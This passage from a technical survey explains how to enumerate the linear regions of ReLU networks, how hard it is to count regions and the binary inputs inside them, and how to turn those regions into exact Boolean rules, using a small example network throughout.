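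Their widest layer with more than two inputs had 256 units and four inputs, and they report 95,954 cells for it. These counts presumably cover only a bounded part of the input space, because 256 random hyperplanes in four dimensions are almost certainly in general position and so divide the whole space into about 178 million cells.

### Crossing walls

A search can also start in one cell and move to its neighbours. A wall is a flat piece of a cell's boundary, and crossing it switches one unit on or off. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, use the following procedure for a single hidden layer:

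1. Run the network on any input and put its pattern in a queue.
2. Take the first pattern from the queue and flip each of its bits in turn.
3. For each new pattern, solve a linear program to see whether its cell is empty. If it is not, add the pattern to the list of cells and to the queue.
4. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty.

In the example network, the search starts at pattern 000, which is the pattern for input 0000. With the strict test, single flips lead to 100 and 010 but not to 001. The search reaches 110 and 101 from 100, then 111 from 110. It rejects 011. It tests each pattern only once, so it needs seven programs.

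Xu and colleagues prove that the search finds every cell that exists. Suppose two existing cells have patterns that differ in K bits, and flipping any one of those bits in the first cell's pattern gives a cell that doesn't exist. Then the K corresponding inequalities are redundant in the first cell, so dropping them doesn't enlarge it. But the second cell satisfies all the remaining inequalities, so it would have to lie inside the first, which is impossible. At least one flip must therefore lead to an existing cell whose pattern is one bit closer to the second cell's, and repeating the argument connects any two cells.

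The proof relies on the loosened test, in which neighbouring cells share their boundary. A strict test can miss cells. For example, two units with pre-activations x1 + x2 − 0.5 and 2x1 + 2x2 − 1 always switch together, so only the patterns 00 and 11 occur. A strict search that starts at 00 would reject both 01 and 10 and stop after one cell. The loosened test accepts these two patterns because of the points on the shared boundary, so the search reaches 11. One can discard the empty patterns with a strict test at the end, or merge units that share a hyperplane before starting.

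In the worst case, the search tests and stores all 2^m patterns. Reverse search, a method by Avis and Fukuda that Drammis and colleagues describe, assigns each cell a unique parent among its neighbours. It enters a cell only from its parent, so it doesn't need to store a list of visited cells. Drammis and colleagues add that growing patterns unit by unit has the same best known bounds on running time and is usually much faster in practice.

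A bounded domain reduces the work because a unit whose hyperplane misses the domain never switches inside it. Xu and colleagues find these units first, then flip only the bits of the remaining units. On the unit cube, this check needs no linear program for the first layer, because a unit's largest pre-activation is its bias plus the sum of its positive weights, and its smallest is its bias plus the sum of its negative weights. For h1 these values are 1.5 and −0.5, so its hyperplane cuts the cube. The hyperplanes of h2 and h3 also cut it.

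The largest networks in their study had five inputs and 300 hidden units, and produced advice for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Another network, for recognising handwritten digits, had 784 inputs and 60 hidden units. In both cases they searched only limited regions, such as the images that differ from a given one by at most 0.05 per pixel, and stopped as soon as they found a violation of the property they were checking. Some searches of the digit network passed through more than 10,000 cells before finding a violation. These results don't show that one could list all the cells of networks of that size.

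*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) also uses wall-crossing to check safety properties. Its search can write each finished cell and its affine map to disk, keeping only the activation patterns in memory. For a random network with two inputs and two layers of ten units, the search found 166 cells, out of 1,048,576 conceivable activation patterns. The largest system in the paper, which steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, had about 100,000 cells. Extracting exact rules for all inputs requires the complete list of cells, whereas a safety check can stop at the first unsafe one.

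Gaines and Bi solve one linear program per unit in every cell. The program loosens the unit's inequality by 1 and finds the point farthest in that direction. If that point lies beyond the original boundary, the unit forms a wall of the cell, and flipping its bit gives a neighbour. They prove that, for almost all weights, a cell has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, regardless of the number of units, so in wide networks most of the programs find no neighbour. Their networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units had about 5.03 million cells on average, which required some 320 million programs. About ten of the 64 programs per cell revealed a neighbour. With 128 hidden units, complete enumeration was infeasible, and they stopped after 8 million cells.

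The wall test can also shorten extracted rules by identifying redundant conditions. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020), the first version of Vincent and Schwager's method, notes that some of a cell's inequalities are often redundant. In the cube, h1 must be active whenever h3 is, so the rules for cells 101 and 111 can leave out the condition x1 + x2 > 0.5.

### Working through the layers

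Flipping a first-layer bit in a deeper network changes the formulas for the later units. Gaines and Bi directly cross the wall between the two cells and recompute the formulas on the other side. The old and new formulas agree on the wall, so for almost all weights no other unit switches there.

Balestriero and LeCun instead search a deep network one layer at a time. They first list the cells of the first layer. In each cell, the second-layer pre-activations are affine, so the second layer can be searched like a first layer whose domain is that cell. This search divides the cell further, and the process repeats for each later layer. For the small network of Sudjianto and colleagues, one search of the first layer and four of the second would find all 22 cells.

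Xu and colleagues nest their wall-crossing search in the same way. They count two second-layer cells as neighbours only if both lie in the same first-layer cell, where the formulas are the same. Drammis and colleagues grow patterns unit by unit in the later layers. They say the expected total running time of their algorithm is at most a constant times the product of the number of layers, the width of the widest layer, the final number of cells and the time for one linear program.

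Vincent and Schwager object that methods of this kind produce no result until they have processed the last layer, and must store all the intermediate cells. This is true if the search completes each layer over the whole domain before starting the next. If the search instead follows one first-layer cell through all the layers before starting on another cell, as each processor does in the program of Drammis and colleagues, finished cells appear early.

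### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To describe a ReLU network, each hidden unit gets a variable z that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. Let g be the unit's pre-activation and h its output, and suppose g lies between −L and U throughout the domain. Four inequalities then describe the unit:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ g, h ≤ Uz and h ≤ g + L(1 − z).

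With z = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = g, and the first then gives g ≥ 0. With z = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second then gives g ≤ 0. For h1 in the unit cube, L = 0.5 and U = 1.5. The domain must be bounded so that L and U exist.

The z values in the solver's solution form a pattern. To find another, one adds an inequality that excludes that pattern. For 110, the inequality is (1 − z1) + (1 − z2) + z3 ≥ 1, which every other pattern satisfies. The list is complete when no solution remains. Points with g = 0 again need care because they allow either value of z.

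The solver fixes some of the z variables, lets the others take fractional values, and abandons that choice of fixed values if the resulting linear program has no solution. This resembles growing patterns unit by unit, and the worst case is again exponential in m. An advantage for rule extraction is that one can also require the inputs to be 0 or 1, so the solver lists only cells that contain a binary input.

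Serra and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to count cells in a bounded domain, as did Cai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) in *Getting away with more network pruning*. According to Stargalla and colleagues, Serra and colleagues count all activation regions, including those without volume, while Cai and colleagues count only full-dimensional ones.

### Running every binary input

Scanning the inputs finds the cells without any geometry. The scan runs the network on each binary input and stores the activation pattern in a hash table, which quickly shows whether the pattern is new. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) gives the time per example in a data set as one forward pass plus time proportional to the number of hidden units for storing the pattern. For exact rules, the data set has to contain all admissible inputs, because scanning only the training data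 misses cells that contain no training examples.

The scan finds exactly the cells that contain binary inputs. Its results also reflect any rounding errors from running the network, whereas a linear program describes an idealised network and introduces rounding errors of its own. In the example network, the scan takes 16 runs and finds the same six patterns as the searches. If successive inputs differ in only one bit, each first-layer pre-activation changes by a single weight, so updating it takes one addition.

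The following table compares the number of inputs with the largest number of cells that one hidden layer can make.

| Inputs | Hidden units | Binary inputs | Most cells possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 8 |
| 40 | 5 | about 1.1 trillion | 32 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,024 | about 2.4 × 10^16 |

With 40 Boolean inputs and 5 units, solving 32 linear programs replaces running the network on about 1.1 trillion input combinations. At 100 million combinations per second, those runs would take about three hours, which is still feasible. With 60 inputs, they would take about 365 years, while the number of linear programs would still be 32.

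With 10 inputs and 200 units, scanning every binary input takes 1,024 runs of the network. A search for cells might have to cover up to 24 quadrillion, of which at most 1,024 contain a binary input. When the number of binary inputs equals the maximum number of cells, as with 20 inputs and 20 units, the scan is usually faster because running a small network takes much less time than solving a linear program.

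One-hot coding also favours the scan, which can skip inadmissible inputs. The Monks problems have 17 binary inputs, but only 432 runs are necessary.

### The complexity of counting cells

No known algorithm is fast for all networks, and Stargalla and colleagues give reason to expect that none exists. They prove that counting cells is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so an efficient algorithm for it would make every problem in the class #P efficiently solvable. These problems involve counting solutions that are each easy to check, such as the assignments that satisfy a logical formula.

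The proof starts from Linial's result that it is #P-hard to count the pieces into which hyperplanes through the origin divide space. Stargalla and colleagues turn the hyperplanes into a network with the same number of cells. They choose a point that lies on none of the hyperplanes and orient each weight vector so that its unit is active at that point. They set all biases to 0 and make the output the sum of the hidden units.

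The orientation ensures that every cell has volume. If an input lies on some of the hyperplanes, moving it slightly away from the chosen point makes the tied pre-activations negative and leaves the other units as they were. The pattern stays the same, so its cell has volume. For example, with three inputs, the hyperplanes x1 = x2, x2 = x3 and x1 = x3 divide space into six pieces, one for each order of the inputs when all three differ. The units ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x3) and ReLU(x1 − x3) are all active at (3, 2, 1), so they make exactly six cells. If the third unit were ReLU(x3 − x1), there would be a seventh cell with no volume, the line x1 = x2 = x3, where all three units are inactive.

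The count is the same under all six definitions of a linear region because no two cells have the same affine map. In each cell, the map's coefficients are the sum of the active units' weight vectors. If two cells had the same sum, cancelling the units they share would leave the sum over units active only in the first cell equal to the sum over units active only in the second. But at a point inside the first cell, the first group of units has positive pre-activations and the second group has negative ones, so the two sums cannot be equal.

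If regions are defined only by the function a network computes, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region. A network has more than one activation-pattern cell exactly when some first-layer weight is nonzero, which is trivial to check.

This proof encodes a formula in a network. The formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of literals, and each clause gets one first-layer unit. For the clause x1 ∨ ¬x2, the unit is ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2)), which on binary inputs is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For a binary input, the sum of these units is 0 exactly when the input satisfies the formula.

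Inputs between 0 and 1 can spoil the construction. The four clauses x1 ∨ x2, x1 ∨ ¬x2, ¬x1 ∨ x2 and ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 can't all be true, yet all four units are 0 at (0.5, 0.5). Stargalla and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, the sum over all inputs of the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1. The network's output is

ReLU(ε − penalty − sum of the clause units), with ε = 1/(n + 1).

The network outputs ε at each satisfying assignment and 0 everywhere outside small boxes around those assignments. If the formula has no satisfying assignments, the network computes the constant 0 and has one region. So deciding whether the network has more than one region is as hard as deciding whether a formula can be satisfied.

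The clause units alone make rule extraction hard. A network with one hidden layer that outputs 0.5 minus the sum of the clause units assigns class 1 to exactly the binary inputs that satisfy the formula. Any method that quickly produced exact DNF rules for such networks would therefore also quickly determine whether the formula can be satisfied.

The number of regions is also hard to approximate when regions are defined only by the function the network computes. Stargalla and colleagues build networks with three hidden layers that have one region if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2^n + 1 if it is satisfiable, so even a rough estimate of the count would show whether the formula is satisfiable. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of cells in a single hidden layer within a polynomial factor.

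Stargalla and colleagues also derived bounds on running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm can decide in 2^o(n) time whether a formula with three literals per clause is satisfiable. Here n is the number of variables, and the exponent grows more slowly than n. Under this assumption, no algorithm could count the function-based regions of networks with two or more hidden layers in 2^o(n) time, with n now the number of inputs. In work released on October 26, 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), posted by Anthropic, also refutes it. The bounds on counting regions depended on the hypothesis, so they are no longer supported. The #P-hardness and NP-hardness results still hold because their proofs do not use it.

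Memory is less of an obstacle than time. An algorithm can test the 2^m patterns one by one with linear programs and keep only a running count, so counting cells needs only polynomial space. Stargalla and colleagues prove the same for full-dimensional cells and for affine regions. Counting cells this way takes time exponential only in the number of hidden units. Five units give at most 32 patterns to test, and extra inputs only make each test somewhat slower.

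## Counting the binary inputs in each cell

A list of cells does not show how many binary inputs each one contains. A cell with no binary inputs needs no rule. For any other cell, the count is the number of inputs its rules must cover. The counts also provide a quick check on the list. Every binary input lies in exactly one cell, so the counts must add up to 2^n, and a lower total means the search missed a cell.

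### Share, volume and training data

The share of a cell is the number of binary inputs in it divided by 2^n. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, interpret such a ratio as a probability. Here, it is the chance that an input lands in the cell if a fair coin flip decides each bit. When one-hot coding makes some inputs inadmissible, it is more useful to exclude them from both the cell's count and the total. For the Monks problems, the total would then be 432 instead of 131,072.

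For the example network, scanning all 16 binary inputs gives the counts directly. The last column shows each cell's share of the unit cube's volume.

| Pattern | Binary inputs in the cell | Count | Share | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0000, 0001, 0010 | 3 | 18.75% | 9.6% |
| 010 | 0011 | 1 | 6.25% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0100, 1000, 1010, 1100 | 4 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 101 | 1001 | 1 | 6.25% | 2.9% |
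| 110 | 0101, 0110, 0111, 1110 | 4 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 111 | 1011, 1101, 1111 | 3 | 18.75% | 9.6% |
| 001 and 011 | none | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A cell's share of the binary inputs can differ from its volume because binary inputs sit only at the corners of the cube. For example, h3 is active where x1 + x4 > 1.5. In the square formed by x1 and x4, this region is a triangle with an area of 1/8, but it contains one of the four corners, so h3 is active on a quarter of the binary inputs. The cell 0.25 < x1 ≤ 0.75 fills half the cube but contains no binary inputs.

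A cell's share of the training data also differs from its share of the possible inputs, because real records are not spread evenly over all bit strings. With 40 binary attributes there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so a million different records cover fewer than one in a million of them. A cell could hold most of the records but only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Baluta and colleagues found a similar gap in trojaned networks, which an attacker has trained to give a chosen output whenever the input contains a certain pattern. The attack's success rate on test images could differ significantly from its rate on all inputs containing the pattern.

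### Dynamic programming over partial sums

In the example network, the activation pattern depends on three sums: x1 + x2, x2 + x3 + x4 and x1 + x4. If we set the inputs one at a time, two ways of setting the first k inputs may give the same three partial sums. The remaining inputs then affect both in the same way, so we only need to record how many settings produce each combination of partial sums.

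Dynamic programming uses this to count inputs without listing them. It keeps a table of the partial sums reached so far and the number of ways to reach each combination. The table starts with (0, 0, 0) and a count of 1. For each input, the algorithm builds a new table by adding every entry's count to two new entries, one with the same sums (the input is 0) and one with the input's weights added to them (the input is 1). Here x1 adds (1, 0, 1), x2 adds (1, 1, 0), x3 adds (0, 1, 0) and x4 adds (0, 1, 1).

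In this small network no two binary inputs have the same three sums, so the table would end with 16 entries and save nothing. Capping the sums helps. The weights are all non-negative, so once x1 + x2 reaches 1, h1 will be active whatever the other inputs are, and there is no reason to distinguish 1 from 2. The other two sums can stop at 2 for the same reason. After x1, x2 and x3, seven entries remain, and x4 then determines the pattern:

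| Capped sums after x3 | Count | Pattern if x4 = 0 | Pattern if x4 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 000 | 000 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 000 | 010 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 100 | 110 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 100 | 111 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 110 | 110 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 1 | 110 | 111 |

The entry with count 2 stands for the prefixes 101 and 110. Adding the counts for each pattern gives 3, 1, 4, 1, 4 and 3, the same totals as the scan.

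The running time depends on the size of the weights. If unit j has integer weights whose absolute values add up to Wj, its partial sum can take at most Wj + 1 values. With m units, the table therefore has at most (W1 + 1)(W2 + 1)…(Wm + 1) entries, and the running time is proportional to n times this product. For 40 inputs and three units with weights of −1, 0 or 1, the table has at most 41^3 = 68,921 entries, while a scan would check 1.1 trillion input vectors. For ten such units the bound is about 10^16 entries, which is more than the number of vectors in the scan.

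The biases need not be integers, because an integer sum exceeds 0.5 exactly when it is at least 1. A one-hot attribute with k values becomes a single step with k options, so the program never counts inadmissible inputs. If the attributes are independent and the frequencies of their values are known, multiplying each count by the frequency of the chosen value gives each cell's probability under that distribution instead of its share of the inputs.

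The same method can count the class-1 inputs in a cell, since y > 0 is one more condition on a weighted sum. In cell 110, only the input 1110 satisfies this condition. In a network with several hidden layers, the formulas for later units depend on which earlier units are active, so each activation pattern of the earlier layers needs its own table.

### Counting with decision diagrams

An ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD, stores a Boolean function as a graph. Each node tests one input and has two outgoing edges, one for 0 and one for 1. Every path tests the inputs in the same order and ends at a leaf marked with the function's value, 0 or 1. The graph stores identical subgraphs only once.

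The OBDD for "h2 is active", that is, x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 2, has four nodes besides the leaves. The top node tests x2. Two nodes test x3, one for a sum of 0 so far and one for a sum of 1. One node tests x4, for a sum of 1. The other paths end before x4 because the result is already decided. For example, if x2 and x3 are both 0, the sum can no longer reach 2.

We can find the share of inputs that lead to leaf 1 by working up from the leaf values, giving each node the average of the two values below it. In this diagram the x4 node gets 1/2, the two x3 nodes get 1/4 and 3/4, and the top node gets 1/2, so h2 is active on 8 of the 16 inputs. The averages remain correct when a path does not test an input, such as x1 here. The calculation visits each node once, so its time is linear in the size of the diagram.

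Each cell needs one diagram per hidden unit, all with the same input order. If a unit is inactive, one swaps the 0 and 1 leaves of its diagram. To conjoin two diagrams, one follows both at once, so each node of the new diagram corresponds to a pair of old nodes. In the conjoined diagram for the pattern 110, if x1 = 0, then x2 and at least one of x3 and x4 must be 1. If x1 = 1, then x2 and x3 must be 1 and x4 must be 0. These conditions hold for 3/8 of the inputs with x1 = 0 and 1/8 of those with x1 = 1. The average is 1/4, so the cell contains four of the 16 inputs.

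Conjoining two diagrams with s and t nodes produces a diagram with at most about s × t nodes. The diagram's size can therefore grow exponentially with the number of units, as Shi and colleagues note for a related kind of diagram.

The diagram for a single unit can be large. For a unit with n inputs and real-valued weights, Shi and colleagues give a bound of O(2^(n/2)) nodes, from work by Chan and Darwiche in 2003. After i inputs, there are at most 2^i different partial sums. The remaining n − i inputs can add at most 2^(n−i) different amounts, so they can decide the outcome in at most 2^(n−i) + 1 ways. Each layer of the diagram therefore has at most the smaller of 2^i and 2^(n−i) + 1 nodes. The widest layer is near the middle, which gives the exponent n/2. For 40 inputs, 2^(n/2) is about a million.

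For integer weights, the bound is O(nW), where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The construction stores the dynamic program for one unit as a graph, in which each node represents the next input to test and the threshold that the remaining inputs must still reach.

The order of the input variables affects the size of the diagram, and there are n! possible orders. To avoid searching through them, Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, use a machine-learning method that builds small diagrams when every input is far from the unit's threshold. Their method is of little use for counting because it starts from a list of all 2^n inputs with their outputs, and we could count directly from that list.

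### When rounding changes the function

The integer bound is much lower for small weights, which is a reason to round them. Shi and colleagues suggest multiplying the weights by a constant and dropping the remaining decimals, but this can change which inputs activate a unit.

In their example, 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52, multiplying by 100 gives the integers 115, 95, −105 and 52. This leaves the function unchanged and gives W = 367. Keeping only one decimal gives 1.1A + 0.9B − C ≥ 0.5, which is the same function, and multiplying by 10 then gives W = 35. Dropping all the decimals gives A − C ≥ 0, which is wrong for the inputs 000 and 101. Rounding to the nearest integer gives A + B − C ≥ 1, which matches the original function and has W = 4.

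Rounding is safe if the total error is smaller than the distance from the threshold to the nearest weighted sum. In the example, that distance is 0.42, at the input 101. Keeping one decimal changes the weights and threshold by at most 0.17 in total, so no input can cross the threshold. Dropping all decimals can cause an error of up to 1.67, which is too large to guarantee safety. Finding the nearest sum is itself hard for a large unit.

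Exact scaling is always possible in principle, because a computer stores each weight as an integer times a power of two. With ordinary 32-bit weights, though, W can easily reach tens of millions or more.

Shi and colleagues measured the trade-off on a single threshold unit with 256 binary pixel inputs, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its test accuracy was 98.6% with two digits of precision and about 97.8% with one. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten runs ran out of memory. These results suggest that low precision is good enough for classifying handwritten digits, but they do not show that the rounded unit agrees with the original on every input, which exact rules require. If the rounded network is the one that will be used, the rules only have to match that network.

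### Why counting is hard

It is easy to check whether any binary input activates a single hidden unit, because one does exactly when the pre-activation is positive with every positively weighted input set to 1 and the rest set to 0. Counting all the inputs that activate the unit is much harder. It is equivalent to the knapsack counting problem, which is to count the subsets of a list of weights that fit within a given capacity. Jin, Park and Saha (2026), in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack*, describe this problem as counting the corners of a cube on one side of a hyperplane, and note that it is #P-complete. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the same result for threshold units with rational weights.

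A #P-complete problem is probably far harder than an NP-complete one. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) cites Toda's theorem, which implies that a fast method for any such counting problem would solve every problem in the polynomial-time hierarchy, a large family that includes NP.

With two units, even finding one binary input in a cell becomes hard. Take integer weights w and an integer target T, and let the two pre-activations be

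w·x − T + 0.5 and w·x − T − 0.5.

The pattern 10 requires T − 0.5 < w·x ≤ T + 0.5. For binary inputs w·x is an integer, so it must equal T. The binary inputs in this cell therefore correspond exactly to the subsets of the weights that add up to T. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

For example, the weights 4, 6 and 9 have the subset sums 0, 4, 6, 9, 10, 13, 15 and 19. If T = 13, the cell contains one binary input, 101. If T = 12, it contains none, although the point (12/19, 12/19, 12/19) satisfies both conditions. A linear program would quickly find such a point, but this would not show whether the cell contains a binary input.

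Counting the subsets with a given sum is #P-hard. The textbook proof turns a logical formula with three different literals per clause into a list of decimal numbers. Each variable gets two numbers, one for true and one for false. They share a digit whose target is 1, so any solution must include exactly one of them. Each clause gets a digit that counts its true literals, with a target of 4, and two extra numbers that add 1 and 2 to that digit if included. There is exactly one way to reach 4 if the clause has one, two or three true literals, and no way if it has none. The number of subsets that reach the target therefore equals the number of satisfying assignments.

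The numbers in this proof are very large because they have one digit per variable and clause. With two units and small weights, dynamic programming would solve the problem quickly. With many units, the problem is hard even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The clause units from the proof about counting regions have such weights, and on binary inputs each is inactive exactly when its clause is true. Counting the binary inputs in the cell where all these units are inactive therefore means counting the formula's satisfying assignments.

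*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows the same division for groups of linear classifiers that vote. Counting the inputs in a class takes polynomial time for a single linear classifier with small integer weights, but it is #P-hard for a group of unlimited size, even with small weights. Deciding whether fixing certain attributes guarantees the class is easy for one classifier but coNP-complete for two, and the proof of this also uses subset sum.

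### Exact counting programs

These results concern the worst case, and general-purpose counting programs often do much better. A cell is defined by a set of linear inequalities on variables that are 0 or 1. When the coefficients are integers, computer scientists call such a set a pseudo-Boolean formula. Cells in deeper networks are also defined by linear inequalities, because the activation pattern determines which linear function of the inputs each unit computes.

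*On Top-Down Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting* (Yang, Lai and Meel, 2025) presents PBMC, a program that counts the solutions of such formulas by trying both values of one variable at a time. For cell 110 of the example network, it would count the binary inputs that satisfy x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 2 and x1 + x4 ≤ 1.

- If x2 = 0, the first two conditions force x1, x3 and x4 to be 1, which violates the third. This branch has no solutions.
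- If x2 = 1 and x4 = 0, then x3 must be 1 and x1 is free, which gives two solutions.
- If x2 = 1 and x4 = 1, then x1 must be 0 and x3 is free, which gives two more.

When the remaining variables fall into groups that share no condition, PBMC counts each group separately and multiplies the results. It also stores the count for each subproblem, identified by the unassigned variables, the unsatisfied conditions and the amount still needed to satisfy each one. This works like merging equal partial sums, except that PBMC only visits combinations that its search reaches.

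PBMC solved 1,849 of 3,500 test counting problems within an hour each, while PBCount, the best earlier program, solved 1,773. The problems came from auctions, knapsacks and sensor placement, so the result is only a rough guide to how PBMC would do on neural networks. *An Exhaustive DPLL Approach to Model Counting over Integer Linear Constraints* (2025) applies a similar search to variables that can take any integer value. Its method solved 1,718 random problems, while the best competing method solved 1,470.

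Neighbouring cells in a one-layer network differ in only one condition, so counting each from scratch repeats a lot of work. *Towards Projected and Incremental Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2024) presents a version of PBCount that keeps intermediate results between related problems. In tests of this feature, it completed at least 1.18 times as many problems as other programs. The gain is modest, but a network with thousands of cells would offer many chances to reuse results.

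### Random sampling

The simplest way to estimate each cell's share of the binary inputs is to draw N inputs at random, run the network on each, and record the fraction that falls in each cell. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the estimate for a given cell is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). About 18,450 samples are therefore enough to get within one percentage point for that cell with 95% confidence, however many inputs or hidden units the network has.

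An error of one percentage point is small for a cell with a 25% share, but it makes the estimate useless for a cell with a share of one in a million. Estimating the smaller share with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million samples. If a cell contains a single input out of 2^40, a million samples have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. If N samples all miss a cell, one can conclude only that its share is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence.

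In the example network, a hundred samples would have only a 0.16% chance of missing cell 010, one of the two smallest. In larger networks, sampling is suitable for finding the rules that cover the most inputs, but it can't prove that a cell is empty.

### Approximating a single unit's count

An estimate with a small relative error would be useful for rare cells as well. For one hidden unit, efficient algorithms guarantee such an estimate. They use the knapsack form of the problem, which has non-negative weights and an upper limit. Replacing each input that has a negative weight by its negation makes all the weights non-negative. If the unit has to be active, negating all the inputs then turns the lower limit into an upper one. For instance, x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 2 becomes (1 − x2) + (1 − x3) + (1 − x4) ≤ 1.

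Gopalan, Klivans and Meka (2010), in *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs*, start from the exact dynamic program, whose table may have a huge number of partial sums. They work backwards from the last input, grouping neighbouring partial sums for which nearly the same fraction of completions stays within the limit, so that one partial sum can represent each group. Each group's fraction is smaller than the previous one's by a factor of at least 1 + ε, and no nonzero fraction is below 2^−n, so about n/ε groups are enough, however large the weights are.

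*A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (2010) stores the smallest capacity that allows a given number of subsets, instead of the number of subsets for each capacity. Since the number of subsets is at most 2^n, the table only needs entries for the powers of a number slightly above 1.

Both algorithms take time roughly proportional to n^3/ε. Jin and colleagues reduced this to n^2.4/ε^1.4, ignoring logarithmic factors. They credit Feng and Jin with a randomised algorithm that takes about n^1.5/ε² time.

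The method of Gopalan and colleagues covers only some of the cells with several units. It can handle a fixed number of knapsack conditions at once, but all of them must have non-negative weights and upper limits. In the example network, cell 000 has this form, and so does cell 111 once all the inputs are negated. The other four cells do not. In cell 110, for instance, a larger x1 helps satisfy x1 + x2 ≥ 1 but makes it harder to satisfy x1 + x4 ≤ 1.

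Unless P = NP, no rewriting can remove this restriction in general. An estimate with a bounded relative error must be 0 when the true count is 0 and positive otherwise, so for the subset-sum cell it would reveal whether a solution exists. Baluta and colleagues show that for binarized networks, whose units output only two values, even a polynomial-time randomised scheme for such estimates would imply NP = RP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

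### Approximate counting with a solver

Practical tools get around this barrier by using a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for solutions of logical formulas. The solver takes exponential time in the worst case but is often fast. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind ApproxMC, a leading approximate counter. ApproxMC adds a random parity condition, such as "an odd number of x1, x3 and x4 are 1", which half of the solutions satisfy on average. It keeps adding conditions until the solver can list all the remaining solutions. If k solutions remain after r conditions, the estimate is k × 2^r.

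Cell 110 contains 0101, 0110, 0111 and 1110. The condition that exactly one of x1 and x3 is 1 leaves 0110 and 0111, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, which is correct. The condition x2 = 1 would be an unlucky choice, because all four inputs satisfy it and the estimate would be 8. To limit such errors, the counter stops adding conditions while a fair number of solutions remain, and repeats the process with new conditions.

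Baluta and colleagues built NPAQ, the first tool to apply this to neural networks with formal guarantees. It translates a binarized network into a logical formula and counts the inputs that satisfy a given property. The networks they tested had one to three internal layers of 50 to 200 units, and NPAQ finished 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each.

Translating a unit into ordinary logical clauses adds many auxiliary variables. Yang and colleagues avoid this with a solver that handles threshold units directly. Their counter also produces a certificate that a separate, formally verified program can check. On 960 problems about binarized networks, they obtained certified counts for 827, compared with 41 for the earlier certified method. Checking the certificates exposed a bug in the solver that ordinary testing had missed. The counter also did better than the exact programs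 Ganak and PBCount on these problems.

The guarantee is loose at the settings they used. The estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%. Tighter settings are possible but take longer. Such estimates can show which cells are large, but not whether the counts add up to 2^n.

To use such a counter on a ReLU network, one would give it the conditions for one cell at a time. The direct encoding of Yang and colleagues allows only weights of 1 and −1, with unused inputs left out. The hidden units of the example network meet this requirement, but those of most trained networks do not. For other integer weights, one alternative is to describe the network's arithmetic as operations on fixed-length strings of bits, as a computer does. *CSB* (2026) presents a counter for formulas of this type. It solved 640 of 661 test problems in approximate mode and 418 in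 exact mode. An earlier approximate counter, SMTApproxMC, solved 111.

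## From cells to a Boolean formula

An input belongs to class 1 exactly when its cell's affine map is positive at that input. The formula joins one term per cell with "or". Each term is a conjunction of the hidden-unit conditions that define the cell and the condition that its affine map is positive. The formula is exact but long, so most of the work is in shortening it.

### The construction and its proof

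For each occupied cell, take the inequalities that define it, one per hidden unit, and add the condition that the cell's affine map is positive. For cell 110 of the example network, this gives

(x1 + x2 > 0.5) ∧ (x2 + x3 + x4 > 1.5) ∧ (x1 + x4 ≤ 1.5) ∧ (x1 − x2 − 2x3 − 2x4 + 2.25 > 0).

The formula F is the OR of these conjunctions over all occupied cells.

To prove that F is exact, let q be the activation pattern of any admissible binary input. The input satisfies the unit conditions of cell q and no other cell, because cells don't overlap, a fact Sudjianto and colleagues state as a lemma for networks of any depth. F is therefore true for the input exactly when the map of cell q is positive there. Inside cell q the map equals the network's output, so F is true exactly when the network assigns class 1.

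The proof requires a complete list of occupied cells. If the search misses a cell, F is false for every input in that cell, so the only possible error is classifying a class 1 input as class 0.

Besides checking whether extracted rules hold for a network, Wurm considers whether they contradict each other and whether they determine the output for every input. Most versions of these problems are also co-NP-complete. Rules built from a complete list of cells pass all three tests by construction if each cell also gets a class-0 rule with "at most 0" in place of "positive". But finding the cells can itself take exponential time, so the difficulty remains.

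### A version without activation patterns

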